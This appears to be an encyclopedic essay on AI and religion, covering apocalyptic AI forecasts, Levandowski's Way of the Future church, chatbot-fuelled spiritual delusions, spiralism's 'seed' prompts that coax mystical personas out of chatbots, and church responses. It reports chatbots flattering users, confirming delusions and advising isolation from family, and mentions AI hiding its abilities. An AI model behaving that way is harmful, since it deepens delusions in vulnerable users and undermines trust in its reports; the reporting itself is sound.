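| A world divided between good and evil | Partly: mind is good and the body holds it back | Poor fit: the machine needs no malice |
| Misery in the present world | Yes: people forget, age and die | No: the present world is what people stand to lose |
| A sudden break, coming soon | Yes | Usually |
| A perfect new world | Yes: a virtual one | No |
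| New bodies | Yes: robotic or virtual | No |
| Judgement of the good and the wicked | No | No: everyone dies |
| A certain outcome | Yes, for Moravec and Kurzweil | No: people could still prevent it |

The singularity story fits the apocalypse well, except that it has no judgement. Some of its supporters call the change morally good, but nobody has to deserve it. The extinction story shares little with the apocalypse beyond a sudden break and enormous stakes, which are common to any forecast of a great disaster. In Revelation the destruction clears the way for something better, but in MIRI's argument nothing better follows, and the warning is meant to prevent the extinction.

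Unlike prophets, the people who warn of extinction give probabilities. Hinton admits that these numbers are poor measurements, but anyone who gives one accepts that it may be wrong. Mitchell Howe made a similar point in 2002 about the "Sysop", an imagined AI that would run the world on humanity's behalf. In a passage that Singler quotes, he denied that it was a god, since it would want no worship, would take orders from mortals and "may never even come into being".

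Openness to evidence distinguishes AI predictions from religious prophecy less clearly. Tests can reveal some dangers, but reassuring results prove little if, as MIRI expects, a dangerous machine would hide its abilities. The prediction of extinction resembles prophecy in that respect. Parts of Kurzweil's prediction are easier to check because they rely on projections of computing power, which can turn out wrong.

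### Does the resemblance count against the claims?

Critics sometimes conclude that a claim about AI is false because it resembles religion. Geraci gives a careful version of this argument in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018). He points out that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, so a new one that closely resembles the old ones deserves suspicion.

The suspicion is partly about motive. Many people want to live for ever and see their dead again. A theory that promised both would attract believers even if the evidence were poor, so their enthusiasm is little reason to believe it. This objection applies mainly to the singularity, since few people want humanity to die out, although they may be attracted to the belief that their generation will decide its fate. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, treats the predictions of singularity and extinction as parts of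 the same fantasy and argues that both serve the same interests.

Where a belief comes from, or what it resembles, doesn't settle whether it is true. After the first atomic test in July 1945, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell used religious language to describe a weapon that had just been shown to work. He wrote that the roar of the explosion warned of doomsday, and that it had felt blasphemous to tamper with powers reserved to the Almighty.

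The record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rested on visions or readings of scripture, whereas Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil can at least point to measurable progress. Any record of extinction predictions would contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

The religious scholar Randall Reed argued that people naturally describe superintelligence as godlike, but that unlike earlier gods it might one day exist and have such powers, which would make it dangerous. Singler replies that Reed underestimates how much these scenarios come from a culture steeped in apocalyptic ideas and science fiction. She may be right about their origin, but that does not settle whether engineers could control such a machine.

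Religious images cannot settle arguments about AI, because the same image can support opposite conclusions. In 2025 the investor Peter Thiel suggested on a New York Times podcast that the Antichrist might be someone who promises safety from rapid technological change. A few months later, on the same podcast, the writer Paul Kingsnorth said that technological progress itself would produce "very Antichrist-like" beings.

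The resemblance between AI forecasts and religion is most useful as a reason to check particular steps in the forecasts. Geraci does this when he objects that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely and that Kurzweil's charts leave out economic limits and shortages of materials. Those are good objections whether or not the singularity resembles heaven. His other evidence is now out of date. In 2018 he thought Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and his example of current AI was software that suggests replies to emails. The break-ins of July 2026 make the half of Moravec's forecast about intelligent machines much harder to dismiss, though they do not make it possible to copy a mind into a computer.

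### Experiments on God, awe and AI

If people transfer religious feelings to machines, thinking about God might change how they respond to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People who had God in mind were more willing to consider an AI system's advice on subjects ranging from films to dental treatment. Thinking about God seemed to make people feel small, which reminded them that human advisers make mistakes. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether the effect occurred because God and AI both seem mysterious, but they found no support for that explanation.

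The effect may not exist. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) reports close replications of the five online experiments, none of which produced an effect distinguishable from zero. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, records the attempt as a failure and gives correlations of 0.03 or less for the first four experiments, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. *Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024) argues that the result depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so the question is not fully settled.

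An earlier series of nine studies found that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of them with 1,104 people and did not find that effect either, which is another reason for caution.

A link with awe has better support. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who understand less about AI are usually more open to using it. They did not think AI was more capable or more ethical than other people did, or fear it less, but they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. Explaining a product clearly might therefore make it less attractive to some customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it somewhat mysterious.

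Religious people also seem to consult chatbots more. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

Religious participants' use of chatbots for moral advice seems to reflect a general habit of seeking such advice more than a belief that the chatbot is a kind of god. They asked for moral advice more often from all sources, including those with no connection to religion or AI. Considered alone, this habit accounted for 81% of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots for moral advice in the first survey and 66% in the second. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part, and thinking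 of them as humanlike explained no detectable part once the researchers accounted for the other explanations.

Reading about AI may also affect religious belief. In an experiment reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI then expressed weaker religious conviction. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a temporary change, so it cannot show that anyone lost their faith.

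## People who treat AI as divine

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had co-founded Google's self-driving car project, registered a church in California to worship a god made of software. In 2025, people began telling their families that ChatGPT had revealed them to be prophets. Levandowski's church honoured an AI that nobody had built yet, while the chatbot users revered a product they already had, though news reports often treat the two as one trend. Since the spring of 2025, some of those users have found one another online and begun to share prompts, symbols and something like a creed.

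### A church without a congregation

Levandowski called his church Way of the Future. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the church's stated mission to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society by worshipping that Godhead. Levandowski wanted the church to help power pass peacefully from people to machines. In 2017 he asked a Wired reporter what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god.

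The church's tax return for 2015 lists no income, spending, assets or charitable activities. The full return is on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits. It lists Levandowski as dean, working five hours a week, and two other officers working three hours each, all unpaid. The accountant signed the return at the end of October 2017, after a Wired story had made the church famous. An article from the University of Chicago Divinity School dates that story to September.

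Some journalists suspected the church was a scheme. In February 2017 Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of downloading 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him unless he co-operated, and the next day he drafted bylaws that made him the church's leader until he resigned or died. He had founded the church two years earlier, so the lawsuit can't have been his reason for starting it, but it may be part of why he returned to it.

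In 2019 Anthony Levandowski's church of AI had $175,172, took in one dollar and spent nothing. According to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), the church dissolved at the end of 2020 and Levandowski gave the $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights organisation. The church's 2020 tax return lists only $33,674 in expenses, which does not explain how the rest of the money left the accounts. Levandowski was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

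In November 2023 Levandowski announced a relaunch and told Bloomberg that a "couple thousand people" had joined. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated the figure the next month. The Revealer looked for them in late 2024 and found a Reddit group with 342 members, including its own reporter. The group had a weekly prayer. Its moderator refused an interview, and it was unclear whether Levandowski was involved.

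The anthropologist Webb Keane told The Revealer that only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere. Keane was more troubled that Levandowski had made himself the messenger of a god that did not exist yet and so could not contradict him, and that he had hinted that people who opposed the church might fare worse once machines took over.

The humanist chaplain Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, thinks a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk has had more influence than Levandowski's church. In it, a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. The idea caused such distress on the internet forum LessWrong that the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it. However, Epstein does not say how many people believe it, and people can be frightened by the argument without worshipping the AI it describes.

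### How a conversation becomes a revelation

People who find a spirit in a chatbot often start by using it for ordinary tasks. The KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* describes a man who first used a chatbot to write messages to his wife, Kat. He moved on to philosophical questions, and within weeks he believed he was special and could save the universe. By the time the couple separated, he thought that someone was spying on him and that he knew secrets Kat would never believe. Miles Klee, the Rolling Stone reporter who interviewed Kat, has heard many similar stories, in which the user usually believes they have undergone a great awakening, become a messiah or learned of an apocalypse that nobody else can see coming.

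*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. Six of the logs contained rituals, and four of the users felt they had supernatural powers. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched the human raters' majority label about 78% of the time, so the paper's percentages are approximate.

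These logs and other reported cases suggest how an ordinary conversation can turn into a revelation:

1. The user comes to trust the chatbot on small matters. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical article, traces the process back to everyday use for work, study or entertainment. After enough helpful answers, the user tries more personal or philosophical questions.
2. The user asks a leading question, such as whether a coincidence was a sign, and gets an agreeable answer. Chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement. In the logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user or the user's ideas some grand significance.
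3. The conversation turns into role-play. A chatbot starts out as a polite assistant, but Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, explain that a user can coax it into a very different part without meaning to. A user who writes like a seeker may get replies in the style of an oracle. One chatbot in the logs wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."
4. The character comes back the next day. Saved memory lets a chatbot bring up names and ideas from earlier conversations, and some users get the same effect by hand. One had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.
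5. Other people drop out. Friends get tired or object, while the chatbot will discuss the revelation for as long as the user likes. One 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness spent more than 300 hours in such conversations. In some reported cases, chatbots advised users to see less of their family and friends.

In the later stages, the chatbot's replies can fit the user's life uncomfortably well. One man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it replied with references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis*, the philosopher Lucy Osler says that people "hallucinate with" chatbots, because the user and the software build the false belief together.

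The consequences can be serious. A woman told Klee that her husband, after talking to ChatGPT, decided that a storm approaching their part of Missouri was apocalyptic. He drove off to save people he knew. His car turned up months later, but nobody found him.

It is much less certain that the chatbot causes the delusion. Augustin and colleagues hypothesise an "amplification spiral", in which chatbots copy the user's style, tailor their content to the user and agree too readily, and these features reinforce one another. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, but that could be because attached users both write such messages and talk for longer. People who are already becoming ill may also turn to chatbots more. In the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated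 with a chatbot, which Augustin and colleagues summarise, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic drugs, so either change could have caused the relapse.

The 19 users are also no basis for estimating how often any of this happens. They or their families came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion.

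### Spiralism and Robotheism

Some users who believe they have awakened a chatbot go on to help others do the same. The software engineer Adele Lopez named their belief system "spiralism", after their favourite symbol. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), the spiral stands for the unity, self-awareness and growth of AI. A user and a chatbot character form a "dyad", in which the human often has the title "Flamebearer". Dyads sign their posts with strings of emojis and alchemical symbols, especially triangles.

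Spiralism spreads mainly through text that people copy and paste. A "seed" is a prompt meant to bring out a similar character in somebody else's chatbot. A "spore" stores the details of one character so that its user can revive it later or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. This gives spiralism an advantage over most new religions, because newcomers who paste in a seed can see what looks like an awakening for themselves, without having to trust a preacher.

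Lopez found almost no sign of the pattern before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, nearly always involving ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The surge began weeks before the release of the notoriously flattering late-April version that many people blamed. It also began before 10 April, when ChatGPT became able to remember past chats, although users credit that feature with helping. Lopez suspects an update on 27 March. This is one person's reading of public posts, mostly on Reddit, and the posts cannot show what people were doing in private beforehand.

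Lopez claims that the characters behave like parasites by persuading people to spread them. *Persona Parasitology* examines what this comparison would predict. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI, quoted in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, offers a plainer explanation. He says every new medium has some ideas that encourage people to pass them on. Chain letters did this without having minds. Lopez also found characters that opposed spiralism, and they seemed only to echo their users' views.

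Some of the mysticism may come from the chatbots, though. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* cites a report by Anthropic that copies of its model Claude, left to talk to each other, consistently drifted towards consciousness and spiritual themes. A chatbot may therefore take up such subjects readily when a user hints at them.

It is also unclear how much doctrine spiralists share. Lopez gave several chatbots a message written entirely in symbols and asked what it meant. Most said it was about freeing the mind and heart, along with themes such as cycles, awareness, community, reflection and healing. The details differed. One chatbot's version was advice on keeping human imagination safe, and another chatbot offered no interpretation. Lopez concluded that the symbols communicate something, though not very precisely. Lopez had told the chatbots only that the message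 was meant for an AI, so their agreement shows that the symbols are partly readable, but not that spiralists hold the same beliefs.

Spiralism, which the press often calls a cult, gives each user something more like a private guru. According to Mindplex, cult experts note that it has no leader, doesn't pressure people to join, and flatters its followers instead of abusing them.

Robotheism is similar but more openly religious. Followers feed "sacred prompts" to chatbots such as ChatGPT and believe they have awakened a dormant god, according to *Social (Cult)ure* in The Link, a Canadian student newspaper. Their chatbots call them "spark bearers". The newspaper describes the movement as starting to flood social media but gives no figure for its size.

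### How many believers?

The most frequently cited number in this debate is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, cautions that the figure comes from an automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed. The figure also doesn't measure how many people treat AI as divine, because it may include people with mania who have no religious ideas about AI and would miss someone who calmly prays to a chatbot.

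The other figures in circulation have similar problems.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not a count of believers |
|---|---|---|
| "A couple thousand" | Followers of Way of the Future in 2023 | The founder's own claim, with no evidence |
| 342 | Members of a Reddit group in late 2024 | Anyone could join, including reporters |
| "Hundreds if not thousands" | Accounts that Lopez looked through | Possible cases, not confirmed spiralists |
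| About 560,000 a week | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Measures symptoms, not beliefs about AI |
| 20 | Cases of AI-associated delusions that psychiatrists collected from the media | Journalists chose them, and not all were spiritual |
| 16% of US adults | People who have used AI for companionship | Says nothing about what they think it is |

None of these supports an estimate of how many people regard AI as godlike or as a spiritual authority. The survey by Zheng and colleagues comes closer, but it covered moral advice, not worship. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025) refers to a "growing number" of people who describe AI in divine terms but gives no figure. A useful survey would need a way to identify joke answers. It would also need separate questions about whether a chatbot is conscious, wise or holy, because a person can believe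 one of these without the others.

For now, the organised groups look small and the number of private believers is unknown. The Week called spiralism niche even while reporting on its spread.

### Illness or new religion?

The Link states that Robotheists are suffering from "AI psychosis". Most clinicians who write about these cases are more careful. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disorganised thinking as well as delusions. Many of the reported users had only delusions, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions". Lopez, who is not a clinician, also came to think psychosis was the exception among spiralists.

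Scholars of religion object to describing spiritual beliefs about AI in medical language. Treasure (2025), in *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, collected such beliefs from people who showed no paranoia, delusions or disordered speech. One TikTok creator with more than 600,000 followers discusses souls that pass between machines and human bodies. The spiritual teacher Eckhart Tolle told an audience that a sufficiently complex machine might one day transmit consciousness. Holding these ideas is not a symptom of mental illness, and they are no stranger than much of what established religions teach.

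Both sides can point to earlier reactions to technology. TechRadar notes that the telegraph helped to spread Spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement whose followers tried to contact the dead, and Beth Singler told the site that the new technology of the day seems to have inspired other spiritual movements too. Psychiatrists can cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires.

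Moore and colleagues studied users who had come to harm, while Treasure looked for believers without symptoms. Neither sample shows which group is more common, so neither justifies a single label for everyone who talks to a chatbot about God.

One of Treasure's cases shows why the choice matters. William, a British father, became interested in spirituality after YouTube recommended a video about near-death experiences. He began to read recommendations and phone glitches as messages from a higher power. When a holiday advertisement appeared at what seemed a meaningful moment, he asked for unpaid leave. His employer refused, so he quit and took the trip. Nothing spiritually significant happened. When Treasure met him, he was waiting for his phone to give him another sign.

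William lost his income by acting on the output of an advertising system. He does not appear to have been psychotic, and people have given up jobs for older faiths, but calling what he did a new form of spirituality does not make it harmless. To judge whether someone needs help, it is more useful to ask whether they can still doubt the belief, sleep, work and listen to friends, because the strangeness of a belief is a poor guide. Kat's husband, who could no longer listen to friends, is a much clearer case for a doctor than a TikTok user who thinks machines have souls.

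Online movements make it harder to judge whether a belief is a delusion. Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief delusional if it is ordinary in the person's culture or religion. They now have to decide whether this exception covers beliefs shared by a few hundred strangers on Reddit, many of whom post text written by chatbots.

### What the companies changed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable during long conversations, the kind in which spiritual delusions develop. It said it would make ChatGPT more empathic, direct people to services like crisis lines, and pass some conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. Anthropic also added mental-health restrictions to Claude. Character.AI,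 which lets people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

Most of these measures deal with suicide, violence and children. They would do little for an adult who has calmly concluded that ChatGPT is a god and mentions no plan to hurt anyone. Reducing sycophancy would help more, since ChatGPT would be less likely to agree when the user first suggests the idea.

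Newer models still have the problem. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5 as well as GPT-4o, though they had too little data to say whether the problem had lessened. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested this more directly by giving current chatbots 677 partial histories from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. The chatbots continued to show the behaviour associated with the spirals. Spiralists complain that ChatGPT 5 is less "emergent" than its predecessor, which suggests that something changed, but half of Lopez's seeds still worked on it.

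The companies' promises have not satisfied American officials and lawyers. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

It is harder to tell whether the episodes changed the wider public's trust in AI companies. Americans grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society in early 2025, just as the first wave of spiritual delusions appeared, but YouGov did not ask why, and worries about jobs or politics could explain most of the change. Speakers are usually more believable when they say something against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it made its admission about long conversations. But OpenAI probably gained little credibility, because it spoke only after a grieving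 family had sued it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) raises the further worry that developers might one day exploit people's reverence for a superintelligence, as charlatans have exploited new converts.

Faith in a chatbot can turn into hostility towards the company that makes it. Many of the users Moore and colleagues studied feared that an update would erase the companion they believed was conscious. Some designed rituals and coded messages to protect it, and one concluded that OpenAI was committing genocide.

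## How churches have responded

Christian theologians already had a word, *idolatry*, for what some chatbot users were doing. It means giving the honour that belongs to God to something else, usually an object that people have made. In the Book of Exodus, the Israelites melt down their gold earrings, cast a calf and sacrifice to it. Their offence is worshipping something they made, whatever its abilities, so theologians can bring the same charge against people who revere a very capable machine.

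The fullest Catholic warning against worshipping AI is in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in the last months of Pope Francis's life. It argues that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can talk, or at least seems to. But people design AI, train it on human writing and keep it running, so the note concludes that anyone who worships it is really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

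The note also warns against treating AI as a greater "Other" with which to share responsibilities. This warning applies to far more people than Levandowski's church ever involved. By this standard, someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a marriage may be closer to idolatry than someone who jokes about algorithm gods. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, similarly warned in September 2026 against handing algorithms "decisions that belong solely to human conscience" (ETV Bharat's *Pope Warns About Growing Reliance On Algorithms* (2026)).

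In *Religion And Rogue AI*, James McGrath (religionprof, 2026) is less concerned that AI will rebel than that people will treat the work of their hands as divine. His worry is that people will think too highly of AI, while those who warn of extinction mostly fear that people underestimate it. Both can be right, because AI can be dangerous without being divine.

### The Vatican on dignity and danger

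The Vatican's writing on AI mostly concerns human dignity. In the 2025 note, it objects to scoring citizens on their past behaviour, because people can change and a score may deny them the chance. It also insists that only a person can be morally responsible, so nobody can pass the blame for a decision to software. Leo built on this in his May 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). He compared the risk of dehumanisation to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who tried to build a tower to heaven.

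The 2025 note is much briefer on catastrophic risk, which it covers under warfare. The Vatican reasons that it is a small step from machines that kill without a human decision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, so researchers' fears of an "existential risk" demand "serious attention". The note then calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". MIRI's argument is different because it does not depend on weapons or a malicious user.

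Leo went further in the encyclical, calling for the world to "disarm" AI and writing that autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them". On 28 September 2026, after President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax, a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks. He replied that experts' concerns were not "fake news", according to Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He said a Vatican commission was looking for ways to make sure that AI does not reach "a point of destroying humanity". But he gave no probability or deadline, and said that he was not in panic mode, slept at night and was "relatively optimistic" about finding solutions.

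Press reports have made the Vatican's record sound more dramatic than it is. A Reuters story published in the Cyprus Mail, *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026), opens by claiming that the Vatican warned of an AI apocalypse years before the big American companies did. Its early examples are Pope Francis's 2019 warning that misinformation spread by AI could start a world war, and a 2020 call by the Vatican, Microsoft, IBM and others for AI that does not serve profit alone or gradually replace workers. These warnings are serious, but they concern what people do with AI, not machines escaping control.

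Contacts with the industry inform the Church but could also make it look less independent. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Church leaders have met Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", and that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch. The New York Times later reported that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. The attempt failed, which suggests the Vatican can work with a company without adopting its views.

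American bishops have followed Leo's lead. On 16 September 2026 about 30 of them met for two and a half hours with about seven experts from four technology companies, under rules against revealing who said what (The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026)). More than a dozen bishops then went to Congress to ask for AI safeguards and online protection for children. In November the bishops agreed not to invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who chairs their new task force, admitted in a video that bishops "don't know much" about technology (quoted in WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*). The bishops lack expertise, which is part of credibility, but admitting this may make him seem more honest.

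### Evangelicals and the Book of Revelation

American evangelicals began issuing statements on AI years before ChatGPT. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' ethics commission released twelve articles of principle, with the reassurance that "Christians must not fear the future" (The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*). More than 70 religious leaders signed them. In 2023 Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI, which Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* describes as the first by any denomination. In June 2026 their leaders added Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, which advises ministers to defend human dignity, oppose deception and act with integrity.

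The National Association of Evangelicals has concentrated on public policy. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, its president, Walter Kim (2026), describes joining a multifaith coalition in Rome in October 2025 to sign a statement on AI ethics. Its five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. Most of these could apply to ordinary software, such as a bank's, as well as to a superintelligence. But the signatories also wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

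Other Protestants have moved more slowly. The National Council of Churches, whose 37 member denominations have about 30 million people, held a breakfast roundtable on AI in October 2026. That week its board approved four statements, on religious freedom, a livestreamed execution, Cuba and voting. It put off shared guidance on technology until 2027 (Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026)).

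Some pastors link AI to the Bible's Book of Revelation, which describes a beast from the sea and a second beast that tricks people into worshipping the first. Many Christians identify the first beast with the Antichrist, an enemy of God who rules until Jesus defeats him. Some of these pastors think AI is the second beast, and others think it is the Antichrist himself. The megachurch pastor Greg Laurie calls it "very possible" that AI will play a part in the end times. According to Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026), Laurie and two other pastors who make such claims accept that AI can also do good.

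The Vatican, in its passage on idolatry, cites a verse from the same chapter of Revelation in which the second beast makes an image speak. It uses the verse to warn about talking idols and does not claim that the prophecy is coming true.

At Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, Pastor Joseph Hutchinson told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". He has preached for about fifty years and says people are more anxious about AI than they have been about wars or the economy. He believes AI will help to end the world, but when The Wall Street Journal interviewed him for an October 2026 report, reprinted as Mint's *AI has a god problem*, he hoped that AI would cure diseases and agreed with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. Hutchinson expects Jesus to take believers to heaven before the worst happens, so he worries about other people who are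 not ready.

Correio Braziliense quotes Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who specialises in AI, as saying that talk of the end times flourishes when society changes quickly. Herzfeld thinks it lets people feel that events are part of God's plan. The belief was already common in 2022, when about 40% of American adults, and 47% of Christians, told Pew they were living in the end times, according to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*. AI gave these believers a new candidate for the Antichrist. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina, remembers a grandmother who thought it was Franklin Roosevelt.

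Many Christians reject such readings. The British New Testament scholar N. T. Wright warned in December 2026 that AI threatens human flourishing, but called speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern (The Christian Post, *NT Wright warns of AI dangers*, 2026).

### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel uses the same imagery against people who want to restrain technology. In lectures in 2025, he developed an idea from his podcast interview, that the Antichrist would win power by promising safety. On this view, people who spread fear of disaster would be helping the Antichrist, whatever they intended. Thiel's examples of the Antichrist's footsoldiers include the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and "Brussels bureaucracy", according to *The Antichrist* (2025). By the same logic, the Vatican's call for common international rules on AI would be a bad sign.

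Thiel's warning contains a reasonable political argument. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors and surveillance, and a government could abuse both. This objection doesn't depend on the Antichrist, and the religious version makes it harder to discuss, because people who see a ban as the Devil's work won't negotiate over details such as the number of inspectors. Thiel is also a technology investor who would lose money if technology slowed, so his warning, unlike a resignation, is in line with his financial interests.

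Calling someone the Antichrist has a long political history. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own Protestant country as a new Israel, as Seen & Unseen recounts. More recently, people online have called both Barack Obama and Donald Trump the Antichrist (Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026)). An accusation made against people as different as Napoleon and a climate campaigner is poor evidence about any of them. An evangelical reply, Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?*, doesn't rule out Thiel's scenario but argues that it shouldn't change how Christians behave. It reasons that either the crisis will pass or Jesus will return, and that Christians shouldn't be afraid in either case.

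### Muslim, Sikh and other responses

Islamic tradition has a comparable figure, the Dajjal, a deceiver who performs false miracles before the end of the world. In *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, João Silva Jordão argues that the Dajjal will need AI to perform these miracles. Jordão focuses less on AI going rogue than on a small group, or even one man, using it to carry out catastrophic plans. Apart from the prophecy, his concern is close to the Vatican's worry about malicious users.

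The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which governs Sikh places of worship, has gone beyond warnings and banned using generative AI to depict the Sikh gurus and scriptures worldwide. The developers of a chatbot called KhalsaGPT later stopped active work on it because it might give wrong answers on sacred subjects. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University describe the ban in Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), for which they interviewed 28 British religious leaders from six faiths.

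The 28 leaders interviewed, from six religions, were mostly worried about relationships. A rabbi said that a bot cannot hold the hand of a dying person, and a Buddhist leader said that a robot cannot experience suffering. All 28 saw a clear divide between people and machines. The sample is too small to represent six religions, but the leaders' agreement suggests that the objection to AI as a spiritual guide does not depend on Christian ideas about idols.

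### Robot preachers and chatbot saviours

For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues first surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar gives sermons. The visitors had heard either Mindar or a human priest. Those who heard Mindar found their preacher less credible and donated less than those who heard the priest. However, the visitors were not randomly assigned to a sermon, so those who chose the robot may have been less devout to begin with.

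The second study removed that problem by randomly assigning 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from a priest or from a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot again seemed less credible and attracted smaller donations. In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon attributed to either a person or an AI program. They found the AI's sermon less credible, partly because they doubted that a program could think and feel. Jackson and colleagues argue that preachers become credible by showing that they believe what they preach, often by making sacrifices for it, and that a robot makes no such sacrifices.

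These were fixed sermons, heard or read once. A chatbot that answers a lonely person's own questions at any hour might do better, and there is demand for one. The makers of Ask Jesus claim that it gained 30,000 monthly active users within three days.

The South African philosopher Anné Verhoef tested five of the most popular Jesus chatbots, which speak in the first person as God. No church had created or endorsed any of them, according to North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel*. The companies that made them earn money from advertising or subscriptions; Text with Jesus charges $50 a year. Verhoef fears that these companies will adjust the theology to whatever keeps users online. Moore and colleagues' findings on flattery make that plausible, since a Jesus chatbot that always agrees with its users would probably be popular.

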